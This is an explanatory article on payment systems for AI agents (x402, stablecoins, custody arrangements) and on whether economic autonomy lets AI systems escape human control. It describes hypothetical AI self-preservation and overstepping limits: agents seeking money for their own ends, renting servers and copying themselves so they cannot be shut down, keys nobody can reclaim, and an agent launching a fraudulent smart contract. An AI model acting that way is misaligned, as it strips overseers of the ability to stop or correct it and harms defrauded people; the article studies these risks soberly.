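# Machine-to-machine currencies and the economic autonomy of AI systems as a source of risk

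## The basic notions behind money for machines

A machine currency is any money that software or a robot can receive, hold and spend directly, whether or not it was designed for machines. Bitcoin and the digital tokens that track the US dollar are examples. Programmers have discussed money for machines since the 1990s. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or a payment account. In the summer of 2024, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase announced a transaction between AI agents that each had access to digital money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) opens with this transaction and argues that such access creates new kinds of harm.

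Suppose an agent writes a short daily note on the prices of some digital tokens and needs market data. CoinGecko's *Instant Access to Crypto Prices & Market Data with x402* advertises such data to agents at one cent per request, with no account and no human intervention, while CoinGecko's developer documentation quotes half a cent. The agent's software sends a request, the seller's server replies with a price, the software signs a payment, and the data come back within seconds. Ten requests cost five or ten cents. A person set the task and supplied the money at the start, but nobody approved the individual purchases. The same sequence works for other goods, such as the weather forecast in Base's *Pay for services with x402*.

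A price quote for half a cent is harmless, but people are unsettled by how many such payments can go through without anyone's approval. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports on a single account that paid about seven tenths of a cent roughly three times a second, day and night, for 52 days. The public record doesn't show whether an AI system made the payments, since a simple script would leave the same trace. Banks and payment companies usually catch problems at a confirmation step, a hold or a review queue. Hodge (2026) points out in *Who’s Actually Paying?* that there is no point at which to apply these controls when one piece of software signs the payment and another posts it. Payments this small also fall below the amounts that trigger scrutiny, and there are too many of them for the controls to handle. The sums are still trivial. Hodge, who works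 for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, estimates that agents using x402 move between $5,000 and $11,000 a month.

The legal scholar Kolber (2018), in *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*, argues that people who fear intelligent machines are really afraid of giving machines control over important matters, which is different from intelligence. On that view, a mediocre program that controls money can be more worrying than a brilliant one that doesn't.

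### Keys, ledgers and tokens

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the example, the principal is whoever wanted the daily note. A script that fetches the same forecast every morning at a fixed price is ordinary automation, not an AI agent, although its payments look identical to an agent's on a public ledger.

That ledger is usually a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in common, with no company in charge. A digital signature can prove that the owner of some coins agreed to a transfer, but it cannot stop the owner from signing the same coins over to two people. A bank prevents this by keeping the one list of balances that counts. *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2014) explains that the Bitcoin design of 2008 was the first widely used system to do without the bank. The participating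 computers agree on the order of transactions, so the second attempt to spend a coin fails. They cannot settle the order by a simple vote, because a cheat could invent thousands of voters. Bitcoin instead makes each participant do expensive computation and pays for it in new coins, so a cheat would have to match the computing work of all the others combined. Some other blockchains, including Ethereum, now require participants to put down a deposit instead of doing this computation.

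A blockchain records coins as belonging to an address, which is something like an account number. Each address has a private key, a secret number that is all anyone needs to spend the money there. To pay, software combines the key with the details of the transfer to produce a signature. The other computers on the network check the signature mathematically and check nothing else about the payer. Anyone who copies the key can spend the money, and if every copy is lost, no one can. A wallet is the software that holds keys and signs payments.

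A user can leave the private key with a company, which signs transactions on request but can also refuse. With self-custody, the user holds the key, so no company can refuse or reverse a payment. Control can also be shared. For example, a Bitcoin address can require two signatures out of three, and a person could hold one of the keys while an agent holds another. The next section covers how agents' wallets divide this power in practice.

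Bitcoin's price moves too much to be convenient for buying weather forecasts. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep the value of a national currency. Usually a company issues it and can freeze the tokens at a given address. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value moved by the payment method in the opening example was in one stablecoin, USDC. An agent can therefore be the only holder of its key and still have its money frozen by the issuer.

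A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed the idea in 1993, long before there was a network to run it on. Omohundro gives the example of a farmer's insurance against bad weather. The contract holds the payout, receives a weather reading and releases the money if the reading meets the agreed condition, without an insurer having to decide the claim or being able to contest it. Somebody must still supply the reading, because a program on a blockchain cannot observe the weather itself. Marino and Juels stress that once such a program is running, even its creator cannot ordinarily alter the code. They imagine an agent, instructed to increase its holdings, that launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The scheme might go on taking in victims after everyone had recognised it as a fraud.

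Most landlords, electricity suppliers and tax offices want bank money, meaning an ordinary balance in dollars or euros. To turn digital money into bank money, the holder normally sends it to an exchange, a company that buys and sells digital currencies. The exchange sells the coins and transfers the proceeds to a bank account. It can refuse to do this, and if it follows the rules on identification, it learns who the customer is. A service that converts digital money into bank money is called an off-ramp. Marino and Juels regard off-ramps as places where the authorities can still exert control over cryptocurrency, but they also list ways around that control, including exchanges that enforce the rules poorly and mixers, which are services that obscure where coins came from. The holder doesn't need an off-ramp if the seller accepts digital money, as CoinGecko does.

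### Why a bank wants a legal person and a blockchain does not

A bank account must belong to a legal person, which is a human being, or an organisation such as a company, that the law treats as able to own property, make contracts and answer for debts in court. The money in an account is a debt that the bank owes to its customer, so the customer must be someone the bank can owe money to and hold to the account's terms. Governments also require banks, under "know your customer" rules, to establish who their customers are, watch for suspicious transfers and stop some of them. Governments use these checks to act against money laundering, the financing of terrorism and the exploitation of old people. An AI system has no legal personality and no identity document, so it cannot open an account in its own name.

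Software creates a blockchain address by picking a very large random number as the private key and computing the address from it. This takes a fraction of a second and can happen on a computer with no network connection. One program can make thousands of addresses. According to Marino and Juels, the only requirement is a pair of keys. An address involves no debt, and it requires no application, so nobody checks whether a human is creating it. The network works the same in either case.

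Promotional material for x402, the payment protocol behind the CoinGecko purchase, illustrates the practical difference by comparing it with the ordinary process. Ordinarily, a user creates an account with the data seller, registers a means of payment and passes an identity check, buys credits in advance, looks after an access code and only then pays. With x402, the agent only has to pay. This spares developers a nuisance, but it also removes the steps at which somebody had to say who the customer was.

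Agents can spend bank money as well as cryptocurrency, because card networks and payment companies now offer ways for an agent to buy things through its principal's account. A legal person is answerable for those purchases, and the bank knows who it is. With cryptocurrency, control of a private key does not determine who legally owns the coins. A thief controls stolen coins without owning them, and an AI system with a private key may be spending money that belongs to its principal or that has no owner a court could easily identify.

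### The idea before 2024

The idea of software that pays its own costs is older than Bitcoin. In *autonomous agents*, a January 1998 message to a mailing list of privacy activists, the cryptographer Back (1998) proposed a market in processing time, bandwidth and disk space. Programs would travel across the internet and pay for the machines they ran on. They could send their profits to their creators or use them to spread further. Back warned in the same message that a program free to make network connections could pay its costs while breaking into a series of machines and sending back documents, and that a well-funded attacker could cause operators many problems. Back also noted that responsibility for the code would be diffuse if machine owners were not expected to read all of what they hosted, and considered this an advantage. Back did not specify what money the programs would use.

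According to the Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, a forum user called julz was the first to describe a self-funding program that used bitcoin, in 2011, and the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell worked out the idea in the same discussion. Maxwell's *StorJ* (2011) describes a program that runs a file-storage service. Customers pay in bitcoin for each day of storage and each byte transferred, and the program deletes files whose balance stays negative too long. It uses its revenue to rent space on another hosting service and start a copy of itself there.

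Maxwell acknowledged that no AI of the time could find new hosts unaided, and proposed an incentive scheme to get people to do it. The program invites people to submit scripts for installing it on a new service, and whoever makes the offer puts up the full cost plus a margin. The program tests the new copy, sends it some customers and collects a share of the profits. If the copy performs well, the investor is repaid with interest and the copy starts managing itself. If it cheats, the parent program shuts it down and keeps the funds. Improvements to the code come from outside, through new versions that survive because they earn more. Maxwell also suggested that the program could order the paperwork for a company through web forms, giving its assets a legal owner. The essay calls the result the first digital lifeform deserving of the name. It was only a design on paper, and the later storage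 project with a similar name is unrelated. A capable AI agent might depend less on hired human judgement than this design does.

A host who rents out a server can, in principle, read whatever is on it, including a private key. The wiki page on agents proposed special hardware as a remedy. The program would create its key inside a sealed area of the processor that the machine's owner could not read, and the hardware would supply proof of which code was running there. A parent program could then check the proof before sending a new copy its first coins. Engineers now call such a sealed area a trusted execution environment and use it in current attempts to build agents that no host can steal from or tamper with.

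Jeff Garzik, another Bitcoin developer, republished Maxwell's essay in January 2013 with a short introduction. In *StorJ, and Bitcoin autonomous agents*, Garzik (2013) stressed that the design was theoretically "possible", not just "plausible", and compared it to ideas in Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon*. Reason's *Jerry Brito on the Coming Robotic World* uses the same 2006 thriller to show how much had changed. The program in the novel outlives its creator and controls his fortune through shell companies, which it needed because no money existed that a program could hold by itself. Brito argued that after Bitcoin, nothing about a program that funds and runs itself was inconceivable.

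The best-known version is Mike Hearn's self-owning car. Hearn, a former Google engineer who worked on Bitcoin, spoke on machines as economic agents at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on 23 August 2013 (Duivestein, 2014, *The Future of Money*). The BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* describes the scheme. A driverless taxi bids for passengers on an open market and pays for its own fuel, insurance and repairs. It hires human programmers to improve its software and tries each update on half its trips before adopting it. Cars can pool spare earnings to order a new car from a factory, and the new car repays this "birth loan" with a share of its profits. A car that cannot cover its costs runs out of fuel and is salvaged. Hearn chose bitcoin because banks might not accept a machine as a customer, whereas anything that can run the software can have a bitcoin wallet.

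Hearn called this a thought experiment and did not have superhuman AI in mind. His motive was political. A car without an owner could keep its profits low, and a city full of such cars would need no dominant taxi company. David Bailey, an expert on the car industry at Aston Business School, told the BBC that large fleets would still buy and build more cheaply and would push self-owning cars out of the market. His objection is relevant to every later proposal for self-supporting machines, because being able to hold money does not make a machine able to earn it in competition with firms that have owners, capital and lawyers.

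In *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2*, Buterin (2013), the programmer who conceived Ethereum, extended the idea from single programs to whole companies. A corporation might exist only as a network of computers that could carry out its reasoning and keep a bitcoin balance. Omohundro's article of the following year discussed such organisations, which might trade and hire contractors without human managers, and linked them to the growth of connected devices. The research firm Gartner expected 26 billion of these devices by 2020, and many people thought they would need an "Internet of Money" to pay one another. IOTA, a cryptocurrency project from the mid-2010s, aimed to handle these tiny payments between devices.

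Omohundro, an AI researcher, concluded optimistically that smart contracts could hold AI systems to legal and safety rules, for instance by making an automated market levy the right tax on each sale. The article doesn't specify a mechanism, but it introduced early in the literature on machine money the idea that programmable money might restrain machines as well as free them.

Garzik later returned to the subject as chief executive of the blockchain company Bloq, in an interview with Bitcoin.com that Financial Advisor reposted. Garzik expected robots to own property and compared them to corporations, which the law already treats as separate from the people who run them. Garzik asked why robots could not be the key-holders in an arrangement where three of five must sign before an asset moves. The repost half-jokingly added that machines would need a currency of their own once they took over,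 and that they were doomed when they discovered what else bitcoin could buy. Garzik's analogy has a gap, because a signing key does not come with the legal standing that a company gets from the state that registers it.

### Five premises

Most of these writers were enthusiasts. The argument that their idea is dangerous draws on the same facts about keys and ledgers and adds claims about how AI systems behave and what money buys. Set out in full, it has five premises:

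1. AI systems can hold and spend money directly. Software signs the payment, and no person has to act for it to go through.
2. No institution can reliably block or recover some of that money.
3. Some systems will seek money for ends their principals did not set.
4. They can get enough of it, at the least enough to pay for the computers they run on.
5. With enough, they can keep running against human wishes and buy real power, such as more computing capacity, human labour or influence.

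Marino and Juels argue for most of this chain, and suggest that the ability to use a blockchain should count as a dangerous capability in an AI system because digital money converts easily into other resources. The last two premises are closest to the concern of *Self-Sovereign Agent*, in which Qu, Zhao and colleagues study AI systems that could economically sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement. The full conclusion, an AI system that funds itself and that people cannot stop, requires all five premises, but lesser harms require fewer. For example, someone who uses an agent to defraud people relies only on the first two, since the agent is doing what that person wants.

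People might also lose control gradually, even if no system seeks money for itself. People and firms could hand over one ordinary decision after another, such as what to buy, whom to hire or what to charge, to agents that follow their instructions faithfully and deal mostly with other agents. Chaffer (2025), in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, worries that such dealings may form "chains of causation no single entity can control". People might then no longer be able to follow or redirect a large part of their own economy, even if the third premise were false of every system involved.

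## How AI agents hold and spend money

The first premise, that AI systems can hold and spend money directly, is true in the sense that software can sign a payment without a person acting at that moment. How much control people keep depends on custody, meaning who holds the account or key that releases the money. Developers use five main arrangements, which range from an agent using its principal's bank card to an agent spending with a key that nobody can read, including the person who set up the agent.

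### Who can stop a payment or get the money back

People keep the most control when an agent uses its principal's card or bank account. ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, works this way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it is open at first to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, who use it through the company's personal agents, known as dots. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items and total before each purchase and approves them with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that the card network then issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The charge goes to the user's real card, but neither the shop nor the agent sees that card's number.

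When an agent pays with a user's card, the user can stop the payment by withholding approval, and the bank that issued the card can decline it. If the goods are defective, the user can dispute the charge under the card's usual rules. If someone switches off the computer that runs the agent, the shopping stops and the user still has the card.

Users may not keep approving every purchase their agents make. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, welcomes this because an agent that needs approval each time is only "a faster checkout button", but also sees a gap in the card rules. If an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend, the existing dispute process doesn't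 clearly settle who bears the loss, because the user authorised the spending and the airline delivered what the agent ordered.

A developer who wants an agent to pay without asking for approval can rent a wallet from a company such as Coinbase. The company holds the wallet's key and can refuse to sign a payment, and the developer can cut off the agent's access. Once a payment is on the blockchain, neither can reverse it, so a refund depends on the seller. The agent usually runs on a different computer from the wallet, so if the agent's computer goes down, the balance stays in the wallet and the developer can log in and move it. If the wallet company's service goes down, the agent can't pay anyone.

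With a smart-contract account, a program on the blockchain takes over part of the company's role. An ordinary address has one key with unlimited power over the money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes how newer account standards separate the authority to make a transaction from ownership of the key. The principal can keep a master key and give the agent a lesser one, which the contract accepts only for certain payments, such as up to $20 a week. The principal can also cancel the agent's key and withdraw whatever money remains, though completed payments are final. The account survives the loss of the agent's server because it exists on the blockchain. The principal's control depends on holding a master key, and a developer could write the contract without one.

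The developer can also put an ordinary private key on the agent's server. Algithami calls a private key a bearer asset, like cash, rather than a permission that someone can revoke. No company reviews the payments, and no one can undo them, although the issuer of a stablecoin may be able to freeze the balance. The person who runs the server can still shut the agent down or copy the key and take the money, and so could a dishonest hosting company or an intruder. Shutting down the server doesn't secure the money if the agent has already copied the key to another machine, because the coins stay at their address and anyone with a copy of the key can spend them.

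A trusted execution environment, which seals off part of the processor, can keep the key from the server's owner as well. A developer can load a wallet program into the sealed area and have it generate a private key there. If the program contains no instruction to reveal the key, the developer never learns it. The hardware certifies which program is running, so outsiders can confirm that the program alone controls the address.

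When the key to an agent's money is kept in a sealed area of a processor, the developer cannot veto a payment or take back the balance unless the program provides for it. Whoever runs the machine can still cut the power or the network connection. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) treats availability, the assurance that a system keeps running, as separate from secrecy and correct execution, and names it as a strength of blockchains. The effect of a shutdown on the money depends on the design. If the only copy of the key was in the sealed area's working memory, switching off the machine destroys the key and the money can never be recovered. A careful designer would save an encrypted copy that only the same program can open, or share the key among sealed areas on several machines, so that switching off one machine would only interrupt the agent. The seal may also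 fail. The paper attaches "important provisos" to the protection that such hardware offers against tampering and leaks, and a flaw could expose the key to whoever found it.

Whether sealed hardware makes an agent independent of people depends on whose instructions the sealed program accepts. Coinbase also uses this hardware for customers' wallets and, according to its listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, cannot access the keys. Developers on Amazon's agent platform can give agents these wallets, with spending limits and permissions that expire. The hardware protects the customer's control of these wallets against the wallet company, whereas in an agent-only wallet it protects the program's control against everyone.

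### One x402 payment, step by step

The engineers who designed HTTP, the web's basic protocol, reserved error code 402 for "Payment Required". Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* dates this to 1997 and says almost nobody used the code because fixed card fees made payments below a dollar uneconomic and websites relied on advertising instead. Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare revived the code in the payment protocol x402, which launched in May 2025.

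Take the agent from the opening example, which buys market data for one cent a request. Coinbase documents the exchange in nine steps, and *x402 Specification v2* sets out the contents of each message. With the back-and-forth between servers combined, the purchase goes as follows:

1. **Request.** The agent's software asks the seller's server for the latest prices.
2. **Price.** The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the amount, the token and network it accepts, the address to pay and a time limit. Sellers quote amounts in the token's smallest unit. USDC, the usual stablecoin, has six decimal places, so a price of 10,000 units is one cent.
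3. **Signed authorisation.** The agent's wallet signs a message that names the payer, the recipient, the exact amount, an expiry time and a random number for this payment only. In the specification's example, the message is valid for 65 seconds. The software repeats its request with the signed message attached. No money has moved yet.
4. **Verification.** The seller's server passes the message to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature, the payer's balance, the amount, the expiry time and the match with the seller's terms. It also simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.
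5. **Settlement.** The server prepares the data and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the signed message to the blockchain and pays the network's processing fee, known as gas. The stablecoin's smart contract moves one cent and rejects any later attempt to use the same random number.
6. **Delivery.** The server sends the data with a receipt that identifies the transaction.

If the agent already knows the price, it can save a round trip by attaching the signed message to its first request, according to developer guidance from Polygon, another blockchain network.

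The facilitator never holds the money. Cloudflare describes the facilitator's job as checking and broadcasting a transaction that the payer has already signed. The signature covers the amount and the recipient, so the facilitator can't change either. But it can refuse a transaction, as Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* does when a payment involves sanctioned or high-risk addresses. Sellers can use a different facilitator or check and broadcast transactions themselves, so one company's refusal doesn't necessarily stop the sale.

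The order of the steps favours the seller. The server does the work before the payment settles but hands over the result afterwards, so if the payment fails, the seller loses only some computation. The buyer pays before seeing the data. If the prices are stale or wrong, the agent can't dispute the payment as it could a card charge, and can only ask for its cent back or buy elsewhere next time.

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 requests in a month and spends $100 on data. Coinbase charges the seller a tenth of a cent for each settlement after the first 1,000, or $9 in total, which leaves the seller with $91. It charges the buyer half a cent for each wallet operation after the first 5,000 in a month. If each payment counts as one operation, the agent's principal owes another $25. Beyond the free allowance, this signing fee adds 50% to the price of the data. An agent with its own private key avoids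 the fee, so a developer whose agent makes very many tiny purchases saves money by choosing the arrangement with less outside control.

Cards are impractical for one-cent purchases. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, puts the usual minimum card fee at 30 cents, so collecting $100 from 10,000 such purchases would incur $3,000 in fees.

Sellers can reduce their costs further by settling in batches. The buyer deposits a sum and signs a voucher for each purchase, and the seller later claims thousands of vouchers in one blockchain transaction. The payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo built a similar feature into their rival Machine Payments Protocol. According to the data company Dune, an agent using it can authorise a spending limit at the start of a session and then make small payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each one. In both cases the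 public ledger no longer shows every purchase, so the agent's spending is harder for outsiders to follow.

Coinbase no longer runs the x402 standard by itself. On 2 April 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced an x402 Foundation to which Coinbase would contribute the protocol (Linux Foundation, 2026). The new foundation began operating on 14 July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Stripe (Linux Foundation, 2026). It maintains the rules for the messages but doesn't process payments, so it can't block them. Its members also want x402 to work with ordinary cards. A card payment sent through x402 would still pass through a bank that can decline it, so knowing that an agent uses x402 isn't enough to know who can block its payments.

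### Why stablecoins, and why such small amounts

Sellers on x402 set their prices in dollars, and a stablecoin, unlike bitcoin, lets them receive roughly the amount they asked for. USDC has the further advantage that its smart contract accepts a transfer signed by one party and submitted by another, a function that x402 payments usually rely on. The agent therefore needs only USDC in its wallet, and none of the network's own currency to pay for gas. USDC's dominance is also partly self-reinforcing. Hodge found that nearly every seller in the x402 catalogue asks for USDC, so developers have little reason to build an agent that holds anything else.

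Blockchain fees are low enough for a one-cent sale to more than cover them. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, estimated the gas fees for 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, the blockchain network that handles most x402 payments. Their main estimate was $355,583 in total, or about a quarter of a cent per payment. A second estimate, based on more samples, was about a tenth of a cent per payment.

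Small payments suit software better than people. Reading a request to approve a one-cent purchase takes a person more than a cent's worth of time, while a program can make ten thousand such purchases as easily as one. Paying per use also suits agents because they can't always know in advance which sources a task will need, and a monthly subscription to each would be wasteful. Visa distinguishes these purchases from those an agent makes on a shopper's behalf, such as booking a flight. It expects cards to remain suitable for the shopper's purchases and stablecoins to suit payments of fractions of a dollar between programs.

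Most payments by AI agents are small, but most of the money moves in larger ones. LeoDex's *AI agents settle $73M on crypto rails, Keyrock report shows* relays an estimate by the trading firm Keyrock that 76% of agents' blockchain payments are below 30 cents and that most are between one and ten cents. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) reports that payments above one dollar make up 95% of the value sent through the x402 payment protocol on the Base blockchain. A monitoring system that ignores small payments would therefore miss most transactions but still cover most of the money.

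Tiny payments may not need a blockchain. A company could record one-cent purchases in its own books and charge the customer's card once a month, as telephone companies do with calls. Allen and colleagues think agent payments are a promising use for cryptocurrency, but they ask its developers for numbers showing an advantage over centralised alternatives, not just demonstrations that the payments work. The case for stablecoins is clearest when an agent buys once from a seller it has never dealt with, because it doesn't need to open an account first. CoinGecko's *Pay-Per-Use Crypto Data (x402)* offers this service, but CoinGecko labels it experimental and directs established products to its subscriptions. Stablecoin payments also still rely on companies. TFTC notes that an x402 payment on Base depends on both the issuer of USDC and Coinbase, which controls the network.

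### How much AI agents really spend

Blockchain payments are public, so anyone can count them. Working out which ones come from AI agents is much harder. Several organisations have published totals, including *The Web4 Agent Economy*, a study of agents that use blockchains. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) matched payments to 105 addresses that belong to known facilitators and found 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers. The totals differ a good deal:

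| Source | What it counts | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Visa | x402 from May 2025 to April 2026, minus identified tests and self-dealing | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
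| Keyrock, as reported by OpenZeppelin | Blockchain payments by agents, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | x402 on Base | 11.6 million | $0.6 million | 5 cents |

Much of the disagreement comes from the counting rules. An x402 payment looks like any other USDC transfer that one party signs and another submits. Ling and colleagues first counted every USDC transfer sent by any address that had ever relayed such a payment, and got $42.3 billion. Counting only the signed transfers gave $772 million, and counting only those relayed by a known x402 facilitator gave $44.1 million, about a thousandth of the first total.

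In a study for TRM Labs, Hodge tries to separate payments by agents from the rest of the $52.7 million. Three filters remove addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers, leaving $25.6 million, about half the value. Hodge then applies two tests for agents. The permissive test includes payers whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The strict test also requires the pattern to last for months and the payer to either appear in a public register of agents or buy from more than one seller. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the filtered value passes, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025.

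Hodge concludes that most x402 volume does not come from AI agents. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because the tests look for varied purchases, and an agent that buys the same data at the same price every day would fail them. Hodge acknowledges this and notes that many of today's agents may have a single purpose. An ordinary script that makes varied purchases would also be wrongly counted as an agent. The range is a reasonable guess about behaviour, but nobody has a list of confirmed agents to check it against.

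Ling and colleagues examined whether money reached anyone independent of the payer, which avoided the question of who is an agent. They traced where each wallet's funds came from and grouped wallets that shared an unusual source. Of the payments on Base, 21% were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets in the same linked group. Only 15% reached someone outside any such group. In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves and all stopped within two seconds of each other. In another case, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the account that had funded them.

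The motive for inflating payment counts appears to be publicity. Public rankings list services by number of completed payments, and traders use the same statistic to value some tokens. The facilitators paid the gas fees, so inflating the count cost almost nothing. When the largest facilitator introduced a fee on 1 January 2026, daily payments began their largest sustained fall, although some of the biggest groups of wallets were winding down at about the same time. The number of separate payers fell from about 175,000 in October 2025 to fewer than 15,000 in January 2026, and was already falling while total payments were rising sharply.

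This method puts real demand between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money that demonstrably reached a seller in the main x402 catalogue from outside any linked group. The upper figure excludes only payments that the ledger shows to be fictitious. The gap is wide because payments inside a linked group can be legitimate. A company that manages wallets for many customers' agents might fund them all from one account, and the ledger doesn't show whether the company delivered anything in return. Whatever the true figure, few sellers seem to have earned much. The catalogue advertised 25,163 services payable on Base, but these belonged to only 811 recipients, of whom just 249 had ever earned at least $10.

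Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each regular payer's activity rose and fell over the day, with zero meaning equally active at all hours. Customers of services in the catalogue scored 0.79 on average, while the linked groups scored 0.12. The genuine-looking customers apparently follow somebody's waking hours, as one would expect if people were setting the tasks rather than machines buying for themselves. This holds whether an AI agent or a simple script made the payment.

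These studies cover only part of what agents spend. Hodge lists four emerging standards for agent payments and notes that x402 is the only one whose full volume is visible on public ledgers. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet appear in bank and card network records, which outsiders can't inspect. Agents might already spend far more by card than by x402, but card controls would apply to that money.

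Agents may also use money to trade, and perhaps they are more likely to act alone when they do. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects blockchain-based finance to be the first testing ground, because software-controlled addresses can already trade there without opening an account. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, looked for evidence of such trading. One of them belongs to IC3, an academic cryptocurrency research group, and two work at the investment firm Pantera Capital. They started with 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that a market-data site had tagged as AI, narrowed these to the 1,035 that offered trading or investment services, and chose ten of those for close study, favouring large projects of different types.

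Of the ten AI agent projects that Yu and colleagues studied, three actively traded pooled funds, two placed money in passive strategies such as lending, and five gave advice or ran simulations. Four of the projects had public addresses, so anyone could see their transactions, but the researchers couldn't tell whether software had started each trade or a person had signed it by hand. They also interviewed the teams behind two popular toolkits for building such agents. One team said that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, "cannot trade well" without human insight. The other said that few agents on its platform had advanced trading abilities.

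Yu and colleagues draw their evidence on autonomy from ten hand-picked projects and two interviews, and they do not claim that the ten are representative. People sometimes cite the study as a finding about 1,900 projects. The survey ends in November 2025, so it describes agents built on weaker AI models than those available a year later. Better models might trade more competently, but no one could tell from a public address whether a person had approved a trade.

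## The difference between spending money and being independent of people

An agent that can pay without anyone's approval may still run on a computer that someone else can switch off. Some writers nevertheless treat money as the one thing agents still need to become independent. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain-based economy of AI agents, argues that an agent becomes "genuinely autonomous" once it spends its earnings on computing power and on hiring other agents.

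### What a wallet adds

In a survey from the research group IC3, Allen and colleagues list a similar claim among the misconceptions of their field. Many companies that sell wallets for agents say that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and survive by itself. Allen and colleagues reply that "autonomous" has two meanings, which they call intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy. AI researchers use the word in the first sense, for a system that acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. Blockchain developers use it in the second sense, for a program that outsiders can't tamper with, censor or shut down. Today's agents have plenty of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy, because an administrator can shut down their servers.

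A wallet doesn't make the agent more capable or its server harder to switch off. It lets the agent pay and trade without waiting for a person, but this is automation, which a bank's software can also provide. The survey accepts the narrower claim that blockchains treat a payment from software like any other and are hard to censor. These properties protect the agent's payments but not the agent itself.

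The argument refutes the claim that a wallet alone makes an agent independent, but it is less conclusive if the agent also earns enough to rent its own servers. The only people able to switch it off might then work for a hosting company that doesn't know what it is hosting, and the agent could rent another server elsewhere. Allen and colleagues treat this kind of danger separately, using the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for one that nobody can shut down. Someone might release such an agent on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape and copy itself. It would not need to earn money if it ran on stolen computing power.

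### Four properties and four levels

Qu, Zhao, Zhang and Song, computer scientists in Singapore and at Berkeley, set out in April 2026 what an agent would need beyond a wallet. They define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it carries out tasks without a person overseeing it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and spends enough money, computing credit or services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
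- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its strategies, tools or code when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues don't require a self-sovereign agent to choose its own goals. They assume that a developer sets the agent's overall aim, such as steady revenue or long-term survival, and that the agent never changes it. An agent that followed an instruction to earn money forever could therefore be self-sovereign. Whether AI systems would seek money for their own ends is a separate question.

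An agent can have some of these properties without the others, so Qu and colleagues describe four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with tools, using a sponsor's accounts, money and computers | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
| 2 | Control its own money and cover its costs | The hosting company shuts down its server, whatever its balance |
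| 3 | Rent new servers and start copies of itself | People remove copies faster than new ones appear, or conditions change and the agent can't adjust |
| 4 | Also revise its strategies, tools and code | No single company or administrator |

Qu and colleagues thus agree with the IC3 survey about wallets. An agent with a wallet that doesn't cover its costs is still at level 1, and even a profitable agent at level 2 stops when someone shuts down its server.

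The two papers differ on how near the higher levels are. Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents "a near-term possibility" and argue that the parts already exist. Software can hold cryptocurrency, some cloud and AI services accept it, agents can do some paid work online, and developers know how to automate software updates. But they concede that no fully self-sovereign agent exists. Small errors build up over long tasks, and an agent that modifies itself may break something that used to work. Allen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, say current models can't yet copy themselves onto outside servers from start to finish. Identity checks are a particular obstacle, although they expect abilities to keep improving quickly. A later section covers the tests behind their assessment of current models.

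Part of the disagreement arises because Qu and colleagues make a limited claim. They argue that control by cloud companies and governments affects how common such agents become but "not existence", which is easier to defend than a prediction that many will appear. They add that rare systems can matter, as early computer viruses did. That is true, but the damage would depend on what the few surviving agents could do, and being hard to shut down doesn't by itself give an agent much power.

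### Paying for a day of operation

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

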